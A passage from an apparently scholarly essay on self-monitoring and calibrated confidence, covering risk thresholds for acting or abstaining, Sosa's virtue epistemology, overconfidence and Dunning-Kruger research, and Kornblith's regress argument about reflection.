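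Miscalibration does harm only when it puts an attempt on the wrong side of the threshold, so the amount of harm also depends on where the threshold is. If a failure lost only 1 point, the threshold would be 0.5. The underconfident monitor's estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 would then lead the agent to make the right 50 attempts and score +40, even though the monitor's Brier score would still be 0.19.

### When people may withhold an answer

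Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, tested whether people follow a threshold like this when they answer from memory. In their model, a person finds her best answer, estimates how likely it is to be correct, and gives it if the estimate reaches a criterion she sets based on the rewards and penalties.

A witness's memory can be scored for quantity, the share of what she was asked for that she reports correctly, and for accuracy, the share of what she reports that is correct. If she is asked who was at an event and names three of the five people present, with no mistakes, her quantity score is 60% and her accuracy score is 100%. If she adds a fourth name and gets it wrong, her accuracy falls to 75% and her quantity stays at 60%.

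In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. Some had to recall the answers and others chose from five options. At first they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They then retook the test, but could skip questions. Each correct answer earned one shekel, and each wrong answer cost one shekel in one group and ten in the other.

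| Type of test | Correct when forced to answer | Accuracy, mild penalty | Quantity, mild penalty | Accuracy, heavy penalty | Quantity, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Choice of five | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The option to skip made the students much more accurate, but they also withheld some correct answers. The students who faced the heavy penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this and combining the two types of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the heavier penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. Without the adjustment, the heavy penalty appeared not to reduce quantity in the recall group.

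The students became more accurate by screening their answers, not by remembering better. Only about 1% of their answers changed between the two tests. A criterion estimated for each student predicted 92% of the decisions to answer or skip.

The threshold formula gives 1/2 = 0.50 for the mild penalty and 10/11 = 0.91 for the heavy one. The students' estimated criteria averaged 0.61 and 0.84, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. They were too cautious under the mild penalty and too bold under the heavy one. When each error costs ten shekels, someone who is right 88.1% of the time loses an average of about 0.3 shekels per answer.

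However, the experimenters had promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. A student who expected to finish below zero had little to lose by making another error, so some of the boldness may have been sensible. The estimates are also upper limits, so the students may have been closer to the ideal under the mild penalty and further from it under the heavy one.

A second experiment shows how much the gain depends on monitoring. Thirty students answered 90 questions, 30 of them deceptive. For instance, many people confidently say Sydney when asked for the capital of Australia. On the deceptive questions, the students' confidence averaged 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. On 30 ordinary questions, confidence averaged 31% and 28% of answers were right. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones well on the ordinary questions but hardly at all on the deceptive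 ones.

The students had to be right at least half the time to break even, since the penalty for an error equaled the reward for a correct answer. When they could skip questions, their accuracy rose from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary set, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the deceptive set. They relied on their confidence in both sets and applied about the same criterion. On the deceptive set, skipping questions lost them about a third of their correct answers, and about four out of five of the answers they gave were still wrong.

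The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. To check, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with very difficult ones to make a set on which students got 11.2% right when forced to answer. With the option to skip, accuracy rose to 63.0%. So people who know equally little can differ greatly in how reliable their answers are.

Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations also suggest that each further gain in accuracy reduces quantity more than the last, at least when monitoring is good but imperfect. In one of their earlier studies, the option to skip raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and reduced quantity by only 3. A stronger incentive raised accuracy by another 15 points but reduced quantity by 13.

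*No Special K!* (2007) later applied signal detection theory, the theory behind d′, to students' decisions to answer or skip questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. One of its penalties for a wrong answer was a quarter of a point, which makes the threshold for answering 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, exactly the chance of guessing correctly among five options. With no penalty, the threshold would be zero and a candidate should always guess, an incentive that also affects AI systems.

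Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) consider people who can give a less precise answer instead of withholding one. A witness who isn't sure the car left at 9.40 may be sure it left between nine and ten. Similarly, an archer who is unsure of a long shot may be able to walk closer. In the formula, an easier attempt that is still worth something raises the value of declining the hard one.

### Suspending judgment

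Sosa treats suspending judgment as a case of holding back. He at first gave holding back its own aim, to avoid failure, but *Epistemic Explanations* gives judging and suspending the same aim. Greco reports that this aim is to judge if and only if one would judge successfully. Sosa defines success here as getting the answer right aptly.

This allows Sosa to criticise timidity as well as rashness. An inquirer can go wrong by judging when she is too unreliable to do so, or by suspending judgment when she is reliable enough. He tells Marshall that either habit makes her less competent. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be very reliable, but nobody would admire her skill.

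The shared aim does not settle how to weigh the two mistakes against each other. Take the agent whose monitor gives every attempt a 0.6 chance of success. Over 100 attempts, she passes up 60 successes if she always abstains and fails 40 times if she always acts. She would make fewer mistakes by acting, but she should abstain because each failure loses three times as much as a success gains. Sosa allows for this weighing by requiring only that an attempt succeed "reliably enough" and letting each domain determine what is enough.

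In his interview with Marshall, Sosa distinguishes domains by their standards of risk. Invasive surgery has some of the strictest, and tennis and basketball also have standards that a player can violate. Such standards apply less to jazz improvisation than to surgery, and someone doodling on a notepad need not assess risk at all. Hunting is a borderline case. It has no formal definition of success, but knowledgeable observers would tend to agree that some shots are crazy.

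The formula can explain many of these differences. A surgeon who wrongly operates may kill a patient who could have had another treatment, so c is large. An improviser who plays a wrong note loses little, and she would probably be dull if she played only what she was sure of. In basketball, suppose keeping the ball is worth one point on average and a miss is worth nothing. The threshold is then 1/2 for a two-point shot and 1/3 for a three-point shot, so a player who makes 40% of her shots from either range should take the three-point shots but not the two-point shots.

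In judging whether a risk is too great, Sosa counts only values that belong to the activity. A tennis player who hits every ball as hard as he can to scandalise the fans may achieve what he wants, but he is taking too much risk for someone trying to win the match. So an agent can face two risk thresholds at once, one for playing well and one for deciding what to do all things considered.

### Practical stakes

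Belief may not have a threshold of its own, separate from the believer's practical concerns. Suppose a woman remembers that a cake contains no nuts. Her memory may be good enough if she is only curious, but not if she is about to give a slice to a child with a severe nut allergy. Some philosophers conclude that she knows the cake is nut-free in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence is the same. This view is called pragmatic encroachment.

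The formula accounts for her caution without it. The allergy makes a mistake much worse and leaves the value of the cake about the same, so it raises the threshold without changing her chance of being right. High stakes do not always raise the threshold, because doubling a, b and c together leaves it unchanged. If Diana's family is starving, every deer is worth more to her, including the one she may meet later, so she may have no reason to change when she shoots.

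Navarro (2016), in *Acting in Order to Know, Knowing in Order to Act*, explains how Sosa resists pragmatic encroachment. In *Judgment and Agency*, Sosa distinguishes knowledge "full stop" from "actionable knowledge", which is good enough to act on in a particular situation. For knowledge full stop, a belief must be reliable enough to store in memory and pass on to others. Because we cannot foresee what we or they will use it for, the standard depends on general human needs and abilities rather than on one person's present needs.

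A general standard for saying "I know" works less well for people with unusual needs. Suppose people in a community say they know something when they are at least 90% reliable. A listener who needs 80% reliability can act on "I know", but one who needs 99% cannot, even if the speaker is in fact 99.9% reliable. She would need to hear how sure the speaker is and why.

Navarro agrees with Sosa that stakes can be set aside in deciding what someone knows. His objection concerns the person's task. In his example, Alice has a bundle of letters from the 1950s. Many of the writers suspected that the government was reading their post, so they included false information. H. P. Gordon, who wrote many, but not most, of the letters, did not suspect this and always wrote the truth. Alice reads in one of his letters that he has never met a Mr Clark, and believes it.

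If Alice is writing a book about ordinary life in the 1950s, she might have picked up any letter in the bundle and could easily have read a lie. If she is writing Gordon's biography, she reads only his letters, and her source is entirely reliable. Suppose there are 100 letters, of which Gordon wrote 30, and 42 of the other 70 contain lies. Then 58% of the letters she could use for the social history are truthful, compared with all of those she would use for the biography.

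Navarro concludes that whether Alice knows depends on what she is trying to do, even if the stakes of both projects are the same. In the formula, the stakes affect the threshold, while her task affects the chance of success she should compare with it.

The example shows that reliability depends on the range of cases we consider, but it does not show that Alice's interests matter in themselves. Suppose that Alice the historian reads only letters in blue ink because they are easier on her eyes, and that only Gordon used blue ink. She is now as reliable as the biographer, though she has no interest in Gordon. Her reliability depends on which letters she would have read, and her project is only one of the things that can determine that. Sosa could therefore treat the way she selects letters as part of her competence or her situation, and still keep practical interests out of the definition of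 knowledge.

For self-monitoring, Navarro's point holds either way. A biographer who has checked hundreds of Gordon's claims has good evidence that Gordon is reliable, but that evidence no longer applies once the biographer starts using the same letters to write a general history. She may feel just as confident, because the letters look the same.

### When monitoring makes no difference

Monitoring improves an agent's decisions only if it sometimes changes them. An archer in a competition has to shoot, so estimating her chance of a hit helps only if she can use the estimate for something else, such as adjusting her aim.

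Monitoring also doesn't help an agent decide whether to act if every attempt's chance of success is above the threshold. In the worked example, suppose a failure loses only a third of a point. The threshold falls to 0.25, so the agent should make all 100 attempts, even those with a 0.3 chance of success, and a monitor that sorts them correctly adds nothing. The same is true if every attempt is below the threshold, as when a failure loses 19 points and the threshold is 0.95.

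Between these extremes, she should give up no more points for monitoring than it adds to her score over the better of two fixed policies, always acting and never acting. When a failure loses her 3 points, the good monitor earns 30 points over 100 attempts and the better fixed policy earns none, so monitoring is worth using if it takes less than 0.3 points per attempt. Which types of risk she may ignore is a separate question, though the benefits and drawbacks of checking matter to both.

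## How accurately people judge their own chances of success

An agent who follows an overconfident monitor can do worse than one who ignores it, so it matters how often people's monitors are overconfident. Psychologists have used the word for three different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate:

- Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success too highly. A student overestimates if she thinks she got five of ten questions right and she got three.
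- Overplacement is rating oneself too highly relative to others. A student overplaces herself if she thinks her score was the best in the class and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is right. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision lead to different bad decisions. A hunter who overestimates her chance of a hit will take shots she should pass up. An archer who overplaces herself, wrongly believing she is better than her rivals, will enter competitions she is likely to lose. Overprecision discourages people from checking their judgments, because they are already sure they are right.

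The most common experiment does not separate overestimation from overprecision. A person says whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely she is to be right. If she says 90% on questions where she is right 70% of the time, she both overrates her performance and is too sure of her answers. Moore and Healy separate the two by asking people about their score on a whole test. A person can then be too sure that she did badly, so she is overprecise but underestimates her score.

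### Hard tasks and easy tasks

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. The pattern reverses when they compare themselves with others. For example, most people think they are worse than average at juggling and unicycling, but better than average at driving.

Moore and Healy measured both errors in the same people. They gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more money for accurate estimates.

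| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Error in comparing oneself with another student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | −1.36 |

The last column is a student's estimated lead over the other person minus her actual lead. On hard quizzes, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people.

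Vanity could not easily produce both errors at once. Moore and Healy explain them by ignorance. A student comes out of a quiz with only a rough impression of how she did, so it makes sense for her to combine that impression with what she expected beforehand:

estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and should be larger when the impression is less reliable. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them should stay closer to her original expectation.

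Suppose she expected everyone to score 5, and w is ¼ for herself and ½ for others. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, her impression will also be 1 on average, so she will estimate her own score at 2 and other people's at 3. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 9, she will estimate her own score at 8 and theirs at 7. She makes all four errors without any wish to think well of herself.

Such a student can even be perfectly calibrated. Suppose she takes many quizzes and is right to expect an average score of 5 across all of them. On the quizzes where she estimates her score at 2, she will average 2. But if a researcher selects the quizzes on which she scored 1, her estimates for those will also average 2, and she will seem overconfident. The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence of a bias when the researcher has chosen the hard items.

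A student overestimates her chances if she bases her estimate on an easier mix of tasks than the one she now faces. An archer who has always practised at short range will expect too much of herself the first time she shoots at long range, and she will only partly lower her expectations after her first few misses.

Moore and Healy's theory does not explain overprecision, or excess certainty about a score, which appeared on quizzes of every difficulty. Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which each student gave a probability of about 90%. Overall, the true score fell within that range 73% of the time. The figure was 55% for ranges given before the quiz and 86% for ranges that students gave for themselves and the other person just after it. Taking the quiz therefore removed most of the excess certainty, but not all of it.

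### The unskilled and their mistakes

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who are bad at something are also especially bad at noticing it. Kruger and Dunning (1999) argue in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that they are, because in many areas people need the same skill to do a task well and to judge whether they have done it well. A person who does not know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and see nothing wrong when she rereads them. If this is right, a second-order competence sometimes consists largely of the first-order competence it is used to assess.

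Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with Cornell undergraduates. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The other three studies used tests of logic and grammar. After each test, the students estimated where they ranked among their peers, on a scale where 50 is average. The table shows the results for the lowest-scoring quarter of students.

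| Test | Number of students in the study | Actual percentile, lowest quarter | Percentile they gave themselves for the skill | Score they estimated | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12th | 58th | Not asked | Not applicable |
| Logic, 20 questions | 45 | 12th | 68th | 14.2 | 9.6 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 10th | 67th | 12.9 | 9.2 |
| Logic, 10 card puzzles | 140 | 13th | 55th | 5.5 | 0.3 |

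The students with the highest scores tended to underrate themselves relative to others. Kruger and Dunning think these students misjudged other people, assuming that what was easy for them was easy for everyone. To test this, they brought back the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study some weeks later and had each student mark five other students' papers. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom students marked less accurately and did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better papers.

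Popular versions of the claim leave out its limits. Kruger and Dunning do not apply it to physical skills, where a person may understand good performance without being capable of it. A basketball coach who cannot dunk, for example, knows that he cannot. Archery is probably a similar case, since the archer can see where her arrow lands. Kruger and Dunning also do not apply the claim where people have no idea how to begin, as when someone who knows no Slovenian has to translate a Slovenian proverb.

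### A statistical explanation

The pattern in the table could appear even if poor performers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If nobody in a class had any idea how well they did and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the lowest quarter would overrate themselves by about 52 points, because their true average is about the 12th percentile. The highest quarter would underrate themselves by about 22 points. In the 20-question logic study, the lowest quarter overrated their test rank by 50 points and the highest quarter underrated theirs by 18.

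Two ordinary facts combine in this example. When self-ratings track scores imperfectly, people with extreme scores rate themselves less extremely on average (regression to the mean). Most people also rate themselves somewhat above average at familiar tasks, which enlarges the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, object that comparing quarters confuses these facts with a special lack of insight among the unskilled. Scientific American makes a similar point about the raw scores in the logic study. The lowest and highest quarters both guessed they had about 14 of 20 answers right, and neither guess was terrible.

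Luck on the test adds to the problem. According to *The Psychologist*, Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala complain that the typical study uses the same test score both to sort people into groups and to judge the accuracy of their self-ratings. A competent student who has a bad day will then land in the bottom group and seem to overrate herself.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression argument and used the card puzzles to answer it. Each puzzle shows four cards and a rule, such as "any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other." The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The students took the test and estimated their scores. Half then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, after which all the students went back over their own answers. In the lowest-scoring quarter, students with training correctly marked an average of 9.3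 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those without it. The trained students in this group lowered their average estimate of their original score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Ten minutes of teaching changed the estimates, which regression cannot explain, so the study is good evidence that people sometimes need a skill to see that they lacked it. But these puzzles may be a special case. Only one of the 16 possible selections of cards is correct, so choosing at random would solve about 0.6 puzzles in ten. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants solved 0.3. They were evidently applying a wrong method that seemed right to them, much like people who confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital. People who make scattered grammar mistakes may be more likely to notice when they are unsure.

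### Better tests of the same claim

Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for two patterns that regression to the mean alone would not produce. If less able people judged themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the general trend. The trend should also curve, because self-ratings would follow ability more closely among more able people. They found neither pattern among 929 people who rated their intelligence and then took a test. The correlation between measured intelligence and the distance of self-ratings from the trend was −0.05, and a straight line fitted the data.

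That result depends on how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's self-ratings into IQ scores. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) points out that people marked one of 25 boxes, and that the conversion turned box 20 into an IQ of 135, higher than 99% of the population. Someone who marks box 20 more likely means that she is in about the top fifth, an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion exaggerates overrating among able people and hides it among the less able. Hiller admits that he is guessing what people meant by their marks, but one finding indirectly supports him. The most able people in this sample overrated themselves, whereas in most studies they underrate themselves.

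Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used a larger and more representative sample of 4,429 people from a study of Britons born in one week of 1970. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which reduces the influence of a single bad day, and compared the results with the same people's ratings of their own abilities at 10 and 16. A curve fitted the relationship between ability and self-rating better than a straight line, and self-ratings followed ability more closely among the more able. Men tended to overrate themselves and women to underrate themselves, but the Dunning-Kruger effect did not differ between the sexes. The self-ratings came from a few simple questions put to schoolchildren, such as whether they were good at mathematics, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in adults. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking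 the Dunning-Kruger effect*, argues that the effect's influence is negligible and confined to a limited part of the population.

A more direct approach is to write both explanations as models and see which one fits. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) models a person who starts with a prior belief about her ability and updates it as she works through a test. After each question she judges whether she got it right, and has a probability ε (epsilon) of judging wrongly. In one model, ε is the same for everyone, and low scorers overrate themselves only because of their prior beliefs. In the other, ε is higher for people with lower scores, which is what Kruger and Dunning claim.

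The models differ mainly in what they predict for very low and very high scorers, so Jansen and colleagues needed a large sample. They repeated the grammar study with 3,515 people and the 20-question logic study with 3,543, all recruited online. The model in which ε depends on the score fitted better in both studies. In the grammar study, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone who got everything wrong to 0.35 for someone who got everything right. In the logic study, it fell from 0.50, no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35.

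The statistical evidence for the difference is strong, but the difference is modest. Letting ε vary with the score reduced the model's total squared error by about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic, although much of the remaining error is variation between people with the same score, which neither model tries to predict. Even for perfect scorers, the estimated ε is 0.35. Jansen and colleagues treat ε as standing for a general capacity to learn about one's ability from one's performance, so the figure should not be taken literally, but it suggests that the best performers in these tests also had limited insight.

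So people who score low on such tests do overrate themselves, often by a lot. Most of this overrating probably comes from poor information and a fairly favourable prior opinion of oneself, which affect everyone. In grammar and logic, unskilled people also seem to be slightly worse than others at judging their own performance. None of these studies supports the popular idea that the least able think they are better than the experts. In the humour study, for example, more able students tended to rate themselves higher.

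The remedy depends on the cause. A person whose prior opinion of herself is too high can correct it by looking at her past results, but one who cannot recognise her own mistakes needs a teacher, or at least someone else to check her work.

### Aiming beside a penalty

The pointing task in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2003) is the closest laboratory equivalent to choosing a shot, much closer than tests of grammar and logic. A small green circle appears on a touch screen with a red circle beside it or partly covering it, and the participant must touch the screen within 700 milliseconds. Touching green earns points, and touching red can lose up to five times as many. Nobody can point precisely at that speed, so a person who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one.

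The best place to aim depends on how much one's finger strays. As an invented example, suppose a person is aiming at a green strip 10 mm wide with a red area along its left edge. Touching green earns 100 points, touching red loses 500, and touching anywhere else earns nothing. The person's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 mm.

| Aiming point, measured from the red edge | Chance of hitting green | Chance of hitting red | Average points |
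|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm (the middle) | 79% | 11% | 26 |
| 7 mm | 73% | 4% | 53 |
| 8 mm | 67% | 2% | 56 |
| 9 mm | 59% | 1% | 53 |

She should aim about 3 mm to the right of the middle, although she will hit green less often. A person with a standard deviation of 2 mm should move her aim by less than 1 mm.

Trommershäuser and colleagues measured each participant's scatter and worked out the aiming point that would earn the most. After practice, people shifted their aim away from the red circle by about the right amount, and further when the penalty was larger. Their winnings came close to the most that anyone with their scatter could have earned. They seem to have accounted accurately for their own error.

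Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) tested this more directly in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty in a Speeded Reaching Task*. They first trained people to hit a circular target within a time limit, then showed them pairs of targets of different shapes and sizes and asked which would be easier to hit, without letting them try. From these choices, they worked out what scatter each person assumed in their own reaches.

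All participants' touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, but almost all of them chose targets as if the scatter were the same in all directions. About half judged the overall amount of scatter correctly. The rest chose as if their variance were more than four times its true size, so in effect they picked whichever target had the larger area. An archer who judged like this would prefer a long, thin target to a compact one of slightly smaller area, even if she could hit the compact one far more often.

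People can aim well even when they are partly wrong about their own error, because some mistakes have little effect. In the example, her average winnings fall only from 56 to 53 points if she aims a millimetre to either side of the best point. When the red area lies to one side, vertical scatter hardly affects how far sideways a person should aim, so someone who misjudges the shape of their scatter will still aim in about the right place.

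But that cannot be the whole explanation. If the woman in the example aimed as if her variance were four times its true size, she would aim more than 6 mm beyond the far edge of the strip. People whose choices imply such an assumption could hardly aim well if they also relied on it when aiming. The two tasks probably draw on different abilities. Aiming gives immediate results and uses a well-practised movement, so a sensitivity built into the skill may be enough. Comparing two unfamiliar shapes without touching them requires an estimate that a person can apply to a new question. Deciding whether to attempt an unfamiliar shot is more like the comparison, so an archer who aims accurately may still not know her range.

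### Physicians and difficult diagnoses

Doctors must decide when to stop looking and settle on a diagnosis, usually without seeing straight away whether they were right. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne, Meeks and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists, recruited through an online community of physicians, received each case in stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the results of a definitive test. At each stage they named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before the last stage, they could say what else they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference books.

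| Cases | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder | 5.8% | 6.4 |

On the harder cases, the physicians' accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower, but their confidence was less than one point out of ten lower. If their confidence of 6.4 out of 10 on those cases is read as a 64% chance of being right, they overrated their chances by about 58 percentage points. This estimate is rough because nobody told them to treat the scale as a probability.

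More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests. Overall, they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they did notice some of the difficulty. But a doctor who uses her confidence to decide whether to order another test will behave much the same on a case she has a 55% chance of getting right and one she has a 6% chance of getting right. Requiring more confidence before she skips a test would not help much, because her confidence is nearly the same in both cases.

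The hard-easy effect accounts for some of this overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and physicians who mostly see common illnesses could reasonably expect to be right more than 6% of the time. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that physicians are this overconfident in ordinary practice. Even so, they had read the history and test results, and they were only slightly less confident than on the easier cases. Doctors may also see an occasional case this hard in ordinary practice, and they most need to recognize the limits of their ability in those cases.

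### What feedback can and cannot correct

People can learn to state more accurate probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, had people answer general-knowledge questions in sessions of 200 and gave them detailed feedback after each session on how their confidence compared with their success. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks but not to others.

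Weather forecasters, whom Jansen and colleagues mention as an exception to the general rule that people assess themselves poorly, have a similar advantage. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. After a year, she can count how many of the days she gave a 70% chance were wet.

Feedback on results is not enough by itself to make people's estimates of their performance more accurate. The students in Moore and Healy's experiment saw the correct answers and their own scores after every quiz, yet their estimates of their scores did not steadily become more accurate over 18 rounds. Moore and Healy's theory predicts this because each new quiz might be easy or hard, so students could infer little about their next score from their last. A student who was already making sensible use of poor information had little to correct.

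Tournament chess players tend to overestimate their ability, even though they have a public rating that is updated after their games and predicts their results against other rated players. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 players who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. The players put their true ability an average of 89 points above their rating. By the standard rating formula, a player who was really 89 points stronger than her rating would score about 62% of the points against opponents with the same rating, instead of 50%.

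An improving player may be right that her rating lags behind her strength, so Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again a year later. Only about 11% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overrated themselves most, while the top players judged themselves about right.

These players knew their ratings but may have explained away the feedback. Kruger and Dunning point out that failure is harder to interpret than success, because success takes skill, effort and perhaps some luck, while lacking any one of them is enough to fail. A player who loses can blame tiredness or one careless move and keep her opinion of her skill. Kruger and Dunning also note that people seldom hear criticism of their abilities in everyday life. Paying people to assess themselves accurately does not seem to help either, according to earlier work cited by Jansen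 and colleagues.

The forecaster and the chess player both get prompt, clear results, but only the forecaster can check hers against probabilities she stated. The chess player's rating measures how well she plays, and nobody scores her predictions about her games. This may explain why only the forecaster learns to judge her chances accurately, although no experiment here compares the two directly. An archer could copy the forecaster by writing down her estimated chance of a hit before each arrow and later counting how many of her 70% shots hit. She would need separate counts for very different distances and conditions, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results give her little reason to expect good calibration on one kind of shot to carry over to another.

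## When the monitor fails together with the performance

An archer with a fever may shoot badly and still expect to shoot well, but she can check her estimate by counting the holes in the target the next day. Often a person has no such check and must judge her work with the same mind that produced it, so whatever spoiled the work may also have spoiled her judgment. Kruger and Dunning describe a lasting form of this problem in people who lack the skill to see their own mistakes. Tiredness, alcohol or thin air can put an expert in the same position for a few hours.

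### Kornblith's regress

Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, thinks that philosophers expect too much of reflection, by which he means thinking about one's own beliefs and how one came to hold them. He criticised Sosa on these grounds in a 2004 essay and made the case more generally in his book *On Reflection* (2012). His main argument runs as follows:

1. The processes that produce our ordinary beliefs, such as perception and memory, are fallible.
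2. Reflection on those beliefs is fallible too.
3. If a fallible process is not good enough until someone has checked it, then reflection is not good enough until someone has checked the reflection.
4. Checking the reflection takes more reflection, so the demand for checks never ends and nobody can meet it.
5. So either none of our beliefs are good enough, or a fallible process can be good enough without a check.

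Kornblith concludes that the demand for a check was unwarranted. Smithies's *Reflection On* presents Kornblith's argument as a reply to the philosopher Laurence BonJour. In BonJour's version of the clairvoyant's hunch, a man called Norman correctly believes that the President is in New York. BonJour says the belief is unjustified because Norman has neglected his duty to reflect on it. Kornblith answers that Norman's reflections would need the same scrutiny as his hunch, so "no amount of reflective scrutiny is enough".

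BonJour could reject the third premise if reflection were much more trustworthy than the processes it checks. Kornblith cites psychological experiments to show that it often isn't. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose between identical pairs of socks. They tended to choose the pair on the right, but explained their choice by citing differences in colour or texture that did not exist.

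Smithies replies that by reflecting carefully, these people could at least have realized that they had no reason to think the socks differed. He also cites an experiment in which people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to give a reason for each move. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, adds that people can improve their reliability without knowing how their minds work. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice an odd noise and take the car to a mechanic. Similarly, someone who recalls that much of what John told her was false can stop relying on him. Kornblith's experiments show that people are bad at finding the causes of their beliefs, but they can still catch errors through reflection without finding those causes.

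Smithies also offers a way to stop the regress. On his view, a justified belief is one that *could* survive reflection by an idealised version of the believer, who has the same evidence but unlimited ability to reflect. Nobody has to carry out this reflection, so the endless series of checks is unnecessary. This may be a good definition of justification, but it does not help an exhausted doctor tell whether her diagnosis would survive. Smithies accepts that people who reflect badly may sometimes do best not to reflect at all.

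### What a second assessment adds

Sosa can accept Kornblith's conclusion that an unchecked process may be good enough, because he already counts unchecked apt belief as animal knowledge. Kornblith therefore asks him why a checked belief should be any better. In *Human Knowledge and Reflection*, Kornblith argues that when reflection is valuable, a requirement of reliability already explains its value.

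In a 2009 paper, Kornblith gives Norman a second clairvoyant power. Norman now aptly believes that the President is in New York, and also aptly believes that this belief is apt. If someone challenges him, he can only say that he just believes both things. Kornblith calls this "animal knowledge twice over". Sosa's later definition of full aptness also requires the second assessment to guide the first-order performance, but Norman could meet that condition too, by keeping quiet whenever the second power gives him no assurance.

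Norman may still be better off with the second power, even though he cannot defend himself. If it would warn him when the first power failed, he will make fewer mistakes. But if a single power produces both his belief about the President and his belief about his own reliability, whatever makes the first belief wrong will probably make the second wrong too.

Sosa faces a related worry about relying on our faculties to show that those faculties are reliable. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he considers this circularity harmless and calls it virtuous. Wu (2020), in *Do We Need a Bi-level Theory of Knowledge?*, quotes his example of a bad version. Someone reads a gauge, concludes that the reading is true, and repeats this many times. She then infers that the gauge is very reliable because it has been right every time. Her test is worthless because the gauge could not have failed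 it. Walking up to a distant sign is a better test of a person's eyesight, since she may find that she had misread it. She still relies on her eyes, but a blur that misled her at fifty metres may not mislead her at two.

The second-order assessment need not be fully apt, since requiring that would start an endless regress, and Sosa normally requires only animal knowledge at that level. An unassessed assessment can still improve a shot, though Kornblith might ask why it should if an unassessed shot falls short. A proofreader improves a book even if nobody checks her corrections, as long as she catches errors the author missed. The author would catch fewer of these errors by rereading the book himself, and hardly any if he reread it right after writing it, while still tired.

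### When one cause produces both failures

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are inapt. Her monitor flags 80% of the inapt attempts and none of the apt ones, so it misses 20 inapt attempts. Now suppose that an impairment, such as lack of sleep, causes half of the 100 inapt attempts and also cuts the monitor's detection rate for those 50 to 20%. The monitor then misses 40 of them and 10 of the other 50, for a total of 50.

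She could check everything twice. If the second check works exactly like the first and, apart from the impairment, each check misses failures independently of the other, the second check would reduce the missed failures from 20 to 4 when there is no impairment, but 34 would remain when there is. If she instead used an instrument that detects the impairment on 90% of the occasions when it is present, whether or not she feels anything wrong, only 14 missed failures would remain.

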